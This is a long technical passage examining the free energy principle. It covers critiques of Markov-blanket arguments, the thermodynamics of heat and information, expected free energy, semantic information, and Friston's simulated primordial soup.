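When the stream is at 1, the average level of the first pond is also 1. The pond loses 1 by draining and gains 2 from the stream, so on average it is rising at a rate of 1. But the most likely level of the pond always equals the present flow of the stream, which is falling towards zero at an average rate of 1, so the most likely level is falling at that rate too. The first calculation follows the copies of the system in which the stream was at 1. The second finds the most likely pond level for the stream's new flow a moment later. The surprisal gradient is zero at the most likely state because that state, by definition, has the lowest surprisal.

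For weak couplings, Aguilera and colleagues derive the average flow as ½(C_ηb − C_bη)b and the average rate of change of the most likely state as −½(C_ηb + C_bη)b. The influence of the blanket on the outside enters the two formulas with opposite signs, so they agree only if the blanket does not act on the outside, as in an agent that observes but never acts. Agreement also requires that there be no noise, because the most likely external state follows every random kick to b. Over 0.01 units of time, for example, the stream at 1 falls by 0.01 on average, but random kicks typically move it by about 0.14.

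They also ran two simulations, each with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and coupling strengths of +0.1 or −0.1 chosen at random. The first had symmetric couplings between groups and a noise amplitude of 0.1. The second was as favourable to the derivation as they could make it without removing the noise entirely, with an amplitude of 0.001 and no influence of the blanket on external states. In both, they compared the true course of the most likely external state with that of a variable driven by the average flow, and the two diverged. This is a demanding test, because small errors from the noise add up and would eventually separate the two curves even if the average flow were a good guide over short periods. The table avoids this problem by comparing the rates at a single moment.

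The average flow points in the wrong direction in another example, which has one external variable y and one blanket variable b. Here b acts on y with strength 1.2, y acts on b with strength −1, and each decays at a rate of 1. Without noise, every path spirals in to zero, but at b = 1 the average flow of y is about +1.15, away from zero. A defender could reply that this system has circulation between y and b, which Parr and colleagues had ruled out.

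That reply does not help with the symmetric chain, which has no circulation. Its average external flow is zero at every value of b, not only at b = 1. The same is true of any system whose circulation is confined to each group, because the surprisal gradient with respect to η always averages to zero under p(η | b). Since the average flow is always zero, it doesn't describe how the most likely state moves.

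### Inference only on average

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) reply to Biehl and colleagues by discussing circulation between groups and the difference between exact and approximate inference. Aguilera and colleagues report that the reply also limits the claim, so that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation". Friston and colleagues compare this to how neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus.

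To test this on both examples, we hold b at 1, start the internal state at 0, and average over many repetitions. In the symmetric chain, the average internal state rises to 0.5, its expected value for b = 1. The belief it encodes becomes correct and the free energy falls to its minimum, as the theory predicts.

In the pond system, the average level of the second pond passes 0.5 and continues to 1. The free energy falls until the level reaches 0.5, then climbs back to its starting value. Meanwhile the first pond fills to an average of 2, the level that σ assigns to an internal level of 1. The free energy therefore rises even as the second pond approaches the level that correctly represents the first. This happens because the free energy compares the belief with the first pond's levels on occasions when the stream happened to be at 1, rather than with its levels when someone holds the stream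 there. On those occasions the ponds had usually not had time to fill.

Averaging therefore makes the interpretation valid in some systems but not in others. Aguilera and colleagues add that even a correct statement about averages may reveal little about an individual. They compare it to the claim that organisms in a population maximise fitness on average, which does not predict what a particular organism will do because that depends on its history.

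### Friston's original lemma

These difficulties with averages arise because Parr and colleagues assign beliefs to the most likely internal state. In 2013, Friston had assigned them to the actual internal state. His free energy lemma asserts that there is a belief q(η | μ), depending only on the internal state, such that internal and active states descend on

F = −ln p(b, μ) + D(q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | b, μ)).

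He concluded that the belief must then equal the correct distribution p(η | b, μ).

Friston started from systems whose internal and active states already descend on the first term. The lemma therefore holds only if the divergence stays the same whenever an active or internal state changes. Biehl and colleagues give a simple system in which this is impossible. It has one variable in each group, and the only influence between them is from the active state to the external one, with strength 0.5. The correct distribution over η has a mean of a/4. This mean shifts whenever a changes, but the belief does not, because it depends only on μ, which is unrelated to a. The system satisfies Friston's starting condition and has a steady-state blanket, so the lemma is false as he stated it.

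They also show that the lemma can hold while the belief is badly wrong. One example is a symmetric chain of four variables, in the order external (η), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (μ), where neighbours influence each other with strength 0.5. The correct distribution over η depends only on s, and has mean s/2 and variance 1. If the belief is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the internal state, the divergence is s²/8. This does not change with a or μ, so the lemma holds. But the belief never changes, and when s = 10 the divergence is 12.5.

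Friston argued that the gradient of the divergence must be zero, and that the divergence must therefore be at its minimum of zero. Biehl and colleagues point out that if the gradient is zero everywhere, the divergence is constant in the directions in which the gradient is taken, so it has no particular minimum. Even where there is a minimum, it need not be zero.

They accept that these counterexamples do not apply to the later version, which assigns beliefs to the most likely internal state, but they regard it as a different theory. They also say that their criticism does not affect models in which a researcher builds an agent to minimise free energy, because it concerns Friston's claim that anything with a blanket does so without being designed to.

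### What holds for Gaussian steady states

Da Costa and colleagues prove narrower results that do not depend on the descent equation or on confining the circulation. Assuming a Gaussian steady state with an exact steady-state blanket, and that σ exists, they show that the expected internal state given b encodes the correct distribution over external states given b and minimises free energy.

This result concerns the steady-state distribution, so it holds whatever equations of motion produce that distribution. It holds even when internal and external states influence each other directly. In one of their examples, the system has an exact blanket and a σ with slope 1, but the external and internal states act on each other with strengths of 2 and −2, the strongest influences between any of its variables. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless relies on the older assumption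 that the blanket condition ensures internal and active states have no direct coupling to external ones.

Da Costa and colleagues also examine how free energy changes over time. They simulate a linear system with two external, two blanket and two internal variables, starting from a very improbable blanket state, and average over many runs. The average free energy falls almost steadily as the system returns to its steady state. They explain that states with a high steady-state probability have low free energy, so the fall reflects the return to typical states. This explanation would apply to any system that met their conditions, including one that nobody would describe as inferring anything.

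They acknowledge that the average free energy need not fall at every moment. It can rise for a while when circulation is strong compared with the descending flow, and it goes up and down indefinitely in a system that only circulates and has no noise. In another simulation, with separate sensory and active states, it did not fall steadily. The theorem therefore shows where the minimum lies, but not that the system always moves towards it.

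### The link to control engineering

In the same paper, Da Costa and colleagues link active states to control theory by showing that the expected active and internal states, given the sensory state, minimise a quadratic cost. The cost is zero when the sensory, active and internal states are all at their averages, and grows as they move away. The weights in this cost come from the precision matrix of the steady-state distribution and act like the gains an engineer sets on a controller.

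Da Costa and colleagues extend this to proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They report that more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers use PID control or a version without the derivative. For a broad class of Gaussian signals, they can represent the sensory signal as the output of a chain of variables standing for its integral, its present value and its derivative. The expected active and internal states then minimise a cost that penalises deviations of all three from zero.

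But minimising this cost is not the same as correcting an error. For any Gaussian distribution, the cost is lowest when the active and internal states equal their averages for the given sensory state. In the symmetric chain of four variables, the average active state for s = 1 is about 0.67. The active state acts on s with strength 0.5, so it pushes s up by about 0.33 per unit of time, away from its supposed target of zero, whereas a PID controller with the right settings would push s down. The sensory state still returns to zero on average, but only because its own decay outweighs the upward push.

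Some systems with blankets regulate their sensory states, and Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence of PID control in simple molecular systems. To find out whether a given system regulates its sensory states, we need to know the direct effect of its actions, but this cost does not depend on that effect.

### Inference along paths

Friston's group has since developed versions of the theory based on whole histories, or paths. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, by Ramstead and others, uses the term "Bayesian mechanics" for the study of systems whose internal states or paths encode beliefs about external ones. It distinguishes systems in which internal states follow the most likely external state from those in which an internal path follows an external one. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* develops the second description, replacing the most likely state with the most likely path.

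Beck and Ramstead rely on this work in their 2025 response to critics. They grant that the steady-state theory covers only objects whose interactions with their environment are sparse or weak. They argue that the path-based version resolves several of the objections because it does not need assumptions about the steady state.

For the ponds, conditioning on the path, meaning the stream's whole history, removes the conflict between the averages. Each pond's level depends on m, a weighted total of the stream's past flow. Given the path, the expected level is 2m for the first pond and m for the second, so doubling the second still gives the first. The average flow of the first pond is now 2b − 2m, which equals the rate at which its expected level changes. When we knew only the present flow, these two quantities were +1 and −1.

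This success depends on both ponds draining at the same rate. If the second pond drained twice as fast, the effect of older flow on its level would fade sooner. Two histories of the stream could then lead to the same expected level in the second pond but different expected levels in the first, so no map could give the first pond's expected level from the second's at a single moment. We could still work out the expected level of the first pond from the entire expected path of the second, because that path determines the stream's history. But then the whole path would encode the belief, rather than the internal state at any given moment.

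The path version also makes the system look more like a filter in signal processing, which updates its estimate as data arrive, than a search for the right answer. In the original account, internal states change to reduce free energy until their beliefs are correct. In the pond example, the expected internal level already corresponds to the best estimate at every moment, and it changes only because the stream does.

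Beck and Ramstead's paper does not test this form of inference.

### Where the inference reading is proved

The proof covers systems with a Gaussian steady state, an exact steady-state blanket and a map σ. In these systems, the expected internal state encodes the correct distribution over external states given the blanket's present state. Da Costa and colleagues say that the result extends approximately to other steady states if we replace the steady-state distribution with a Gaussian near one of its peaks. Their example is a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, the type of system in which Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues found no blanket.

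There is no comparable proof that a system at steady state with a blanket descends on free energy, and the examples above show that it need not. The review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) nevertheless presents free energy minimisation by internal and active states as a result of having a blanket at a nonequilibrium steady state. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) is more careful, and rewrites the equations of motion as descent on free energy, up to a circulating part, only if the system has a blanket and can also be described as if it had a generative model of what causes its sensory states. However, the second condition means that much of the interpretation as inference is assumed rather than derived.

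For real organisms, the question is partly empirical. Da Costa and colleagues suggest recording an organism's internal states, surroundings, sensors and effectors over time, then testing whether the internal states and surroundings are independent given the blanket, and whether σ exists. They call accounting for such data an outstanding challenge.

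## Stochastic thermodynamics: the heat that belief change gives off

In the third step of their argument, Parr and colleagues conclude that when internal states change the beliefs they encode about the outside, the heat released is roughly proportional to the fall in variational free energy. The derivation uses stochastic thermodynamics, which defines heat, work and entropy for a single random path of a small system.

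### Heat and entropy along one path

Classical thermodynamics deals with systems so large that their fluctuations average out. Water molecules knock a microscopic bead about, so two runs of the same experiment can release different amounts of heat. *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (Seifert, 2012), the standard review of the field, uses such a bead to introduce the main quantities.

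Suppose a force F acts on the bead while it moves a small distance dx. Strong friction keeps the bead from storing appreciable kinetic energy, so the energy F dx passes into the water as heat. The heat q is the sum of these amounts along the path. The force may come from a potential, such as that of a laser trap, or from an outside source of driving. Energy is conserved on every path, so the work done on the bead equals the change in its potential energy plus the heat it gives off.

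Heat can also be written as a ratio of probabilities. If the experimenter leaves the controls alone,

q = kT ln [P(path) / P(reversed path)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and each probability is conditional on the state in which that path starts. For example, let a constant force drive the bead round a ring, giving off 3kT of heat on each lap. Any particular forward lap is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as the same lap run backwards. Without the force, the two are equally likely.

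Heat divided by kT is a pure number, which we can measure in nats, the natural units of information. One nat corresponds to kT of heat, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) puts the energy released by one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, at about 20 kT. If all of that energy became heat, the exact reverse of the event, including remaking the ATP molecule, would be about 500 million times less likely.

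Seifert also assigns the bead an entropy, s = −ln p(x, t), which is the surprisal of its current position under the current distribution. The total entropy change along a path is q/kT plus the change in s. The average rate of this total change is the entropy production, which is zero at equilibrium and positive otherwise. At a steady state the average of s is constant, so the entropy production is the average heat per unit time divided by kT.

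This definition requires the distribution at the current time. Seifert gives the example of particles that start in one corner of a box and spread out. Their entropy rises, but their surprisal under the final, uniform distribution stays constant. The surprisal ℑ that Parr and colleagues use is also defined under the final distribution, so a change in ℑ is not generally a change in entropy.

### Fluctuation theorems

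The second law of thermodynamics holds on average, but total entropy can fall along a single path. Fluctuation theorems show that, at a steady state, a fall of Δs nats is exp(−Δs) times as likely as a rise of the same size. This ratio is about 0.37 for one nat and about 0.00005 for ten.

The best-known result of this type is Jarzynski's equality, from 1997. An experimenter starts with a system at equilibrium and changes some control, such as the position of a trap. If w is the work this takes, then

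average of exp(−w/kT) = exp(−ΔF/kT),

where ΔF is the difference in thermodynamic free energy between the equilibrium states for the old and new settings. (Thermodynamic free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy.) The equality holds however fast the experimenter works, so researchers can measure an equilibrium property of a biological molecule by pulling it apart quickly many times.

Suppose the experimenter drags a bead through water in a trap of fixed shape, so that ΔF is zero. The work then has a Gaussian distribution, and the equality implies that its variance is twice its mean when work is measured in units of kT. If the mean is 2kT, the standard deviation is also 2kT, and in about 16 per cent of runs the bead does work on the experimenter.

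Seifert derives all of these theorems from one, which compares the probability p of each path with the probability p† that any second process assigns to the same path. The comparison uses R = ln(p/p†). The average of exp(−R) under p is the sum of p × p†/p, which simplifies to the sum of p† and equals 1, so the average of R cannot be negative. If the second process is the time-reversed one, R is the total entropy change, and the theorem strengthens the second law. Other choices of the second process give other theorems. Seifert remarks that there is essentially an infinity of them, and that many hold for any random dynamics, even if their quantities are not heat or work.

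### From heat to free energy

Parr and colleagues begin with the heat formula in terms of forward and backward paths. For a system that obeys the Langevin equation, it becomes

q = ∫ (dx/dt) · f(x) dt,

if we choose units in which the noise strength Γ equals kT. They then replace the flow f with its descending part, −Γ∇ℑ, leaving out the circulating, or solenoidal, part. What remains depends only on where the path starts and ends:

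q = −kT Δℑ.

A system that moves from a state with a surprisal of 5 to one with a surprisal of 2 gives off 3kT of heat.

Next they apply this to a path of expected external states, using the map σ from internal to external states, and obtain

q = −kT Δℑ(σ(μ), b) ≈ −kT ΔF,

where F is now variational free energy. The approximation requires the width of the encoded belief to stay the same. In the earlier example of the two neighbours, correcting the belief about the traffic lowered the free energy by 0.22 nats. At 300 K the formula converts this to about 9 × 10⁻²² joules, roughly a ninetieth of the energy from one molecule of ATP.

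The result is closer to conservation of energy than to Jarzynski's relation. A system without circulation has an equilibrium steady state, where kTℑ equals the energy plus a constant. The controls are fixed, so no work is done on the system, and the heat it gives off must equal its fall in energy. Parr and colleagues call the result a limiting case of Jarzynski's relation, but with fixed controls Jarzynski's equality reduces to 1 = 1.

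### The heat that the formula leaves out

At a steady state, average surprisal does not change, so the formula gives an average heat of zero. This is correct at equilibrium but wrong for every driven steady state, including those of living things.

The two-variable system with the round Gaussian cloud is the simplest example of the problem. Its surprisal does not depend on c, the strength of the circulation, so the formula gives the same heat for every c. The actual entropy production is 2c² nats per unit time. If c is 1 and the variables are the position coordinates of a particle in water, the particle gives off 2kT of heat per unit time for as long as something keeps it circulating.

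To calculate such figures we can use a result from Da Costa and Pavliotis (2022), in *The entropy production of stationary diffusions*. If v = Q∇ℑ is the circulating part of the flow, the entropy production is the average of

v · Γ⁻¹v.

Da Costa, who worked on the 2019 paper with Parr, here computes exactly the contribution that the 2019 paper's heat formula omits. In the example of the two ponds fed by a stream, the average squared circulating flow is 14/9 for the first pond, 5/9 for the stream and 7/18 for the second pond. The total is 2.5 nats per unit time, or about 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per unit time at 300 K.

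This figure is based on the assumption that all three variables stay the same when time is reversed, as positions do. Velocities change sign, and so would the flow of a real stream. For questions about heat, it is therefore better to picture the "stream" and the "ponds" as three particles in water, with an outside energy source that lets the first push the other two without being pushed back. Da Costa and Pavliotis warn that for systems with velocities, physicists often use a different definition that flips the velocities' signs.

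In his review, Seifert calls the omitted part housekeeping heat, which is the heat a system must give off to maintain its steady state. The rest is excess heat. With fixed controls, the excess heat is −kTΔℑ, so Parr and colleagues' formula is correct for excess heat but not for total heat. *Free energy dissipation and a decomposition of general jump diffusions*, a 2025 paper, similarly distinguishes the free energy dissipated as a system relaxes towards its steady state after a disturbance from the housekeeping heat it must keep giving off to stay there.

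For an organism, the energy it must keep using is of most interest. Da Costa and Pavliotis describe entropy production as the minimum energy per unit time needed to keep a system in a driven steady state. They say biophysicists use it to measure how much metabolic energy molecular motors use, and they cite a finding that recorded brain activity produces more entropy during effortful tasks. Under Parr and colleagues' formula, an animal whose states fluctuated around their usual values would give off no heat on average.

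Entropy production can also be infinite. Without random kicks, the first pond's level would change at exactly the rate set by the stream and the pond's own drainage. A reversed film would immediately break this rule, so we could tell for certain which way it was running. Recent work extends the theory to systems with infinitely many variables, such as a chemical concentration that varies from point to point. *Entropy Production for Stationary Diffusions on Hilbert Spaces* (2026) gives a condition that such a system must meet for its entropy production to be finite. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Semilinear Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* (2026) defines housekeeping heat for a related class and separates it from the dissipation of free energy.

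### Blankets and irreversibility

An organism needs both a blanket and a supply of energy, but Sakthivadivel proves that neither implies the other. Testing for a path blanket means comparing the system with one in which the internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's history, whereas measuring entropy production means comparing the system with its own time reversal. The examples in the table, including the one-way loop of four variables, confirm that a system can have one without the other.

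| System | Steady-state blanket | Path blanket | Entropy production (nats per unit time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ponds fed by a stream | no | yes | 2.5 |
| Ponds with a direct influence of −2/3 | yes | no | 2.4 |
| Symmetric chain | yes | no | 0 |
| One-way loop, strength 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.5 |

Sakthivadivel suggests judging a proposed boundary by how much dependence remains across it and how much irreversible activity the system needs to keep going. The second measure describes the whole system, so it stays the same wherever we draw the boundary.

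He also gives a lower bound on the energy needed to impose a blanket on a system that lacks one. If the inside and the outside remain dependent given the blanket, making them independent takes at least kT times the information that would have to disappear (for Gaussian systems, the conditional mutual information), under standard assumptions about a system in contact with a single heat bath. In the pond system, removing the 0.053 nats that link the ponds at a single moment would take at least 2.2 × 10⁻²² joules. The bound is zero when the couplings already produce an exact blanket.

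### Two kinds of free energy

Even without circulation, the step from surprisal to variational free energy in the heat formula is problematic. The surprisal in the final formula is that of the blanket and the expected external state, but the internal states have their own distribution and give off their own heat.

We can test this on the symmetric chain, which is at equilibrium. We hold b at 1 and start with a cloud of internal states of the usual width but centred on 0 instead of 0.5. As the cloud returns to its usual place, it gives off an average of 0.125kT of heat, and the free energy of the belief encoded by the average internal state falls by 0.125 nats, in agreement with the formula.

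Now make the external state return to zero twice as fast:

dη/dt = −2η + 0.5b + noise.

The equation for the internal state has not changed, so the internal state still gives off 0.125kT of heat. But the same internal movement now corrects the belief by less, and the free energy falls by only 0.0625 nats. In this type of system, the heat depends on the intrinsic metric (for distributions over internal states) and the fall in free energy depends on the extrinsic metric (for beliefs), so the two amounts match only if the metrics do.

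Parr and colleagues could reply that their formula concerns a path of expected external states, not internal ones. But the heat would then come from changes in the external states and the blanket, not from the inference that the internal states perform.

Variational and thermodynamic free energy share only a mathematical form, and in an organism they should usually move in opposite directions. A well-fed animal stores a lot of thermodynamic free energy, which would reach its minimum only once the animal had died and come to equilibrium with its surroundings. According to the free energy principle, the same animal keeps its variational free energy low.

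*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* compares the two types of quantity in a simulated chemical reaction that forms growing and dividing spots. It concludes that any connection between the two free energies rests on further assumptions. The simulation does not fix an absolute thermodynamic quantity without an additional modelling choice, so the paper compares variational free energy only with a rough stand-in for entropy production based on the reaction rate. The total of this stand-in over a spot depends largely on the spot's size, and the variational free energy also depends considerably on size, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence of a link between inference and heat.

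### Expected free energy

Parr and colleagues also use a fluctuation theorem to derive expected free energy, the quantity that active inference uses to compare courses of action. They write π for the internal and blanket states together. Let p be the distribution over future paths at steady state, and let q be the distribution over future paths given the present expected internal state. With q as the second process in Seifert's general theorem, they obtain

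G ≥ the entropy of q(π),

where G, the expected free energy, is the average under q of ℑ(η, π) + ln q(η | π), and η and π now stand for whole future paths. The entropy on the right is the average surprisal of the system's own future.

They split G into two terms:

- **Risk** is the average divergence of q(η | π) from p(η). It is high when the external states would be far from those typical of the steady state.
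- **Ambiguity** is the average entropy of p(π | η). It is high when the system's own states would reveal little about the outside.

If we read the steady state as a set of preferences, a creature with low G seeks informative data but favours data that match what it already expects. Parr and colleagues compare such a creature to a "crooked scientist".

The inequality has little to do with thermodynamics. It is equivalent to saying that the divergence D(q ‖ p) cannot be negative, which is true of any two distributions, and it involves no heat, temperature or time reversal. Because it holds for every q, it cannot show that a system will take the path with the lowest G. Parr and colleagues use G more modestly, as a principled way to write down the prior beliefs of creatures that plan, and this does not require such a proof.

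The term for risk raises another difficulty. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, both now and at steady state. An animal can look in one direction, where one of two signals reveals the food's location, or in another, where the two signals appear at random. We can take the two actions to be equally typical of the animal, so that their typicality does not affect the comparison.

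| | Informative signal | Random signal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, using the belief after the signal | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.69 |
| G | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The animal has no reason to prefer the informative signal, because the signal raises risk by as much as it lowers ambiguity. Learning where the food is moves the animal's belief away from the 50–50 distribution typical of the steady state, and this shift increases the risk term in the formula.

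The usual remedy is to calculate the risk from the animal's prediction q(η) before it receives the signal, which also fits Parr and colleagues' verbal description of risk. The risk is then zero for both actions, and G is 0 for the informative signal and 0.69 for the random one, so the animal looks where it can learn something. However, the entropy of the signals is 0.69 in both cases, so a G of 0 violates the inequality. The theorem therefore supports only the version of G without this remedy, which does not reward exploration in this example.

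### The cost of useless memory

Other researchers have linked information with heat without using Markov blankets or the free energy principle. Still and colleagues consider a system in contact with a heat bath and driven by a randomly changing signal. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and then the system responds. The system's state comes to carry information about the signal. They call the information about the signal's present value memory, and the information about its next value predictive power. They prove that

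average work dissipated when the signal changes = kT × (memory − predictive power).

Nostalgia is the difference between memory and predictive power, or the part of the memory that is useless for predicting the next value. For example, suppose a switch records which of two equally common values a signal has, and the signal keeps its value from one step to the next 80 per cent of the time. The memory is 0.69 nats and the predictive power is 0.19 nats, so the switch wastes 0.5kT, or about 2.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, each time the signal moves on.

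The nostalgia, summed over all the steps, is a lower limit on the total dissipation, because the system also loses energy while it responds. For example, the second pond, with the stream as its signal, gives off 0.5kT per unit time, of which 0.2kT is due to nostalgia and 0.3kT to the pond's delay in following the stream.

Still and colleagues also use the result to strengthen Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum heat of kT per nat, or about 0.69kT per bit, for erasing information. In a device that keeps a memory of its input, the nostalgia adds to this minimum. They conclude that any system that has to keep a memory, even a single molecule, must be predictive to reach the highest energy efficiency.

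This reason for prediction is quite different from Friston's, which starts from the fact that a thing persists. For Still and colleagues, a system can waste as much energy as its supply allows, and prediction is an advantage only under some pressure to be efficient, such as natural selection. A system with no memory has no nostalgia, so a pebble is efficient in this sense without predicting anything.

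The proof assumes that the system does not affect the signal. This assumption fits a sensor, but not an animal that moves its eyes or warms its nest. Still and colleagues also take the division between system and signal as given.

### Information flow between two parts

Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, consider two coupled systems, X and Y, that can influence each other but never jump at the same moment. Every change in the mutual information between them therefore comes from a jump of either X or Y. If the jumps of X tend to increase the information, X is in effect measuring Y, whereas if they tend to reduce it, X is using the information up or destroying it.

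At steady state the total information stays constant, so one part gains it as fast as the other loses it. Each part then has its own second law. If X gains information at a rate İ, it must give off heat at a rate of at least kTİ. Y can absorb heat from its surroundings at a rate of up to kTİ, which it could not do alone.

Their examples include a pair of quantum dots, tiny islands that here hold at most one electron each. The first dot responds to whether the second is occupied, and this can drive a current through the second against the voltage. An observer who could see only the second dot would think that it broke the second law of thermodynamics. The first dot acts as a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses knowledge of individual molecules to get work without expending any. The second law holds once we include the heat that the first dot gives off in acquiring the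 information.

For the second pond and the stream, the flow of information is 0.2 nats per unit time. The pond gains information at this rate by following the stream, and loses it at the same rate as the stream changes. The rate equals the nostalgia found above because, as *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) notes, nostalgia equals the learning rate at steady state. Since the pond gives off 0.5kT of heat per unit time, its efficiency as a sensor is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent.

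Horowitz and Esposito's second law holds for any division that meets their condition on jumps. We can use it to account for the information and heat a division involves, but, like the existence of a causal blanket, it gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

*Multipartite information flow for multiple Maxwell demons* (Horowitz, 2015) comes closer to the idea of a blanket. In a system with many parts, only those that directly influence a given part can affect its thermodynamics, so we can replace the information flow between that part and everything else with the flow between it and its neighbours. For the second pond, counting only the information it shares with the stream, rather than with both the stream and the first pond, raises the minimum heat from 0.11kT to 0.2kT per unit time. The simplification requires only that distant parts have no direct influence, so it works for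 the ponds even though they have no steady-state blanket.

### Information that a system needs

None of these measures separates the information that matters to a system from the rest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment, and compare how well the system persists with the correlations intact and scrambled. They measure persistence by how low the entropy of the system's distribution is after a chosen time.

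A rock moved to a different field is just as likely to be intact a year later, so its correlations with the original field have almost no value. A hurricane is far from equilibrium, depends on a constant flow of energy and gives off housekeeping heat, but if it is moved to a similar patch of warm ocean, it carries on much as before for at least an hour. A bird also gives off housekeeping heat, but unlike the hurricane it depends on what it knows, so a bird that remembers where it hid food for the winter may starve if moved to another forest.

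Most of the information a system has may be irrelevant to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system with 1,001 bits of information about its environment, where one bit gives the location of food and the other 1,000 make no difference. To find the information that matters, they look for the intervention that destroys as much information as possible without harming the system, which in this example leaves one bit.

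Information can also have negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. This gives a standard for misrepresentation, which Friston's group lacked when they assigned beliefs to expected internal states. The measure is also asymmetric, because it depends only on whether the system persists. The map σ can often run both ways, so that the surroundings encode beliefs about the organism, but a nutrient solution does not need information about its bacteria to persist.

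By this standard, the information that the second pond encodes about the stream has negative value. If we scramble the pond's present correlation with the stream and wait half a unit of time, the variance of its level is 1.32 instead of 1.5, and its entropy is about 0.07 nats lower. This happens because high levels usually coincide with a strong flow, which keeps them high. Without the correlation, they fall back sooner.

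Low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival, because a distribution can have low entropy while being concentrated on states in which the organism is dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else. An alternative measure is the probability of remaining in a specified set of viable states, but nobody knows how to list those states for a real organism. In either case, the scientist chooses the measure, the time scale, the starting distribution and the division between system and environment.

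Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the last choice less arbitrary by comparing all possible divisions of the world into system and environment, and looking for those in which the system has the most semantic information or benefits from it the most. A physical system would then be an autonomous agent to the extent that it scores highly on these measures. Of the thermodynamic results discussed here, only this one comes with a proposal for finding a boundary instead of evaluating one already drawn.

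The proposal would probably leave some of the things an organism depends on outside the boundary. If we counted the hidden food as part of the bird, the bird's memory of where the food is would no longer be information about the environment, and the score would fall. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the search itself, and the choice of score to maximise, to future work.

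## Finding one boundary among many, and following it when it moves

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggested comparing all possible divisions of the world into system and environment. Even a small system has too many divisions to compare them all, and many of them have a Markov blanket without corresponding to anything we would call a thing. Flames and organisms also move or replace their material, so a method for finding them has to track the boundary as it changes.

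### How many blankets there are

Suppose a fuse is divided into 200 positions, each of which exchanges heat only with its immediate neighbours. Any two positions with at least one other between them separate the stretch inside from the rest of the fuse, so that neither acts directly on the other. The fuse has 19,701 such stretches. Beck and Ramstead point out that every stretch of a fuse would count as a thing under the usual definition, whatever its temperature and whether or not it is burning.

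The number of possible boundaries grows further if the boundary can differ from one moment to the next. We can treat each position at each moment as a separate node, with arrows from the same position and its two neighbours a moment earlier. Under Pearl's rule, the blanket of a single node has ten nodes: its three parents, its three children and the children's four other parents, which are the two nearest positions on each side at the same moment. Every speck of matter has such a blanket at every instant, so Beck and Ramstead call the definition "too expansive to be of practical use".

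Checking the candidates one at a time is not feasible, because with 128 parts there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose just eight of them as the inside of a thing. Beck and Ramstead note that finding blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets stay still, so no known method solves every case quickly.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* makes use of the many possible boundaries by building the things at each scale from the blankets of smaller things. We can then describe a planet by its surface, or zoom in to a city, its commuters, their brains and their neurons. No scale is privileged in general, and the one that matters depends on the thing we are describing. This approach doesn't require us to say what the smallest things are, but it doesn't tell us which groups to count as things at any given scale.

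Friston's group has usually narrowed down the possible blankets by requiring a blanket to keep the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead consider this requirement both too strict and too lax. It excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the flame's blanket elements change as it moves, but it admits every stretch of the fuse.

### Friston's simulated soup

In his 2013 paper, Friston tried to find a blanket in a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which we can picture as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that follow the Lorenz equations. Subsystems less than one unit apart influence each other's electrochemical states. They repel each other strongly at close range, attract each other when their electrochemical states are in step, and feel friction and a pull towards the centre. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third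 of the subsystems from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds and then looked for a blanket in three steps. First, he made a table A with a 1 wherever one subsystem had influenced another at any time in the last 256 seconds, and a 0 everywhere else. Next, he combined the entries into

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The three terms pick out a subsystem's children, its parents and its children's other parents, as Pearl's rule requires. Finally, he used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each subsystem a score for how firmly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. The eight subsystems with the highest scores became the internal ones, and B then identified their blanket. This left 82 external subsystems, so the blanket had 38.

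The result looked rather like a cell, with a small loop of internal subsystems surrounded by active subsystems, and sensory ones further out. But much of this layout follows from the method. Subsystems influence each other only when they are close, so the eight most interconnected ones are likely to lie close together, with their blanket around them. Friston chose the number eight, and the procedure would pick out eight internal subsystems even in a soup with no organisation.

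Friston then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He compared the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems with the movement of each external one over 512 seconds, and repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 external subsystems had a stronger relationship with the inside than any did in the reversed data. He gives the probability of this by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more. For five or more it is about 0.0034, if we treat the subsystems as independent.

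The relationship is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence that the inside anticipates what happens outside, because the analysis used internal activity from up to 16 seconds both before and after each movement.

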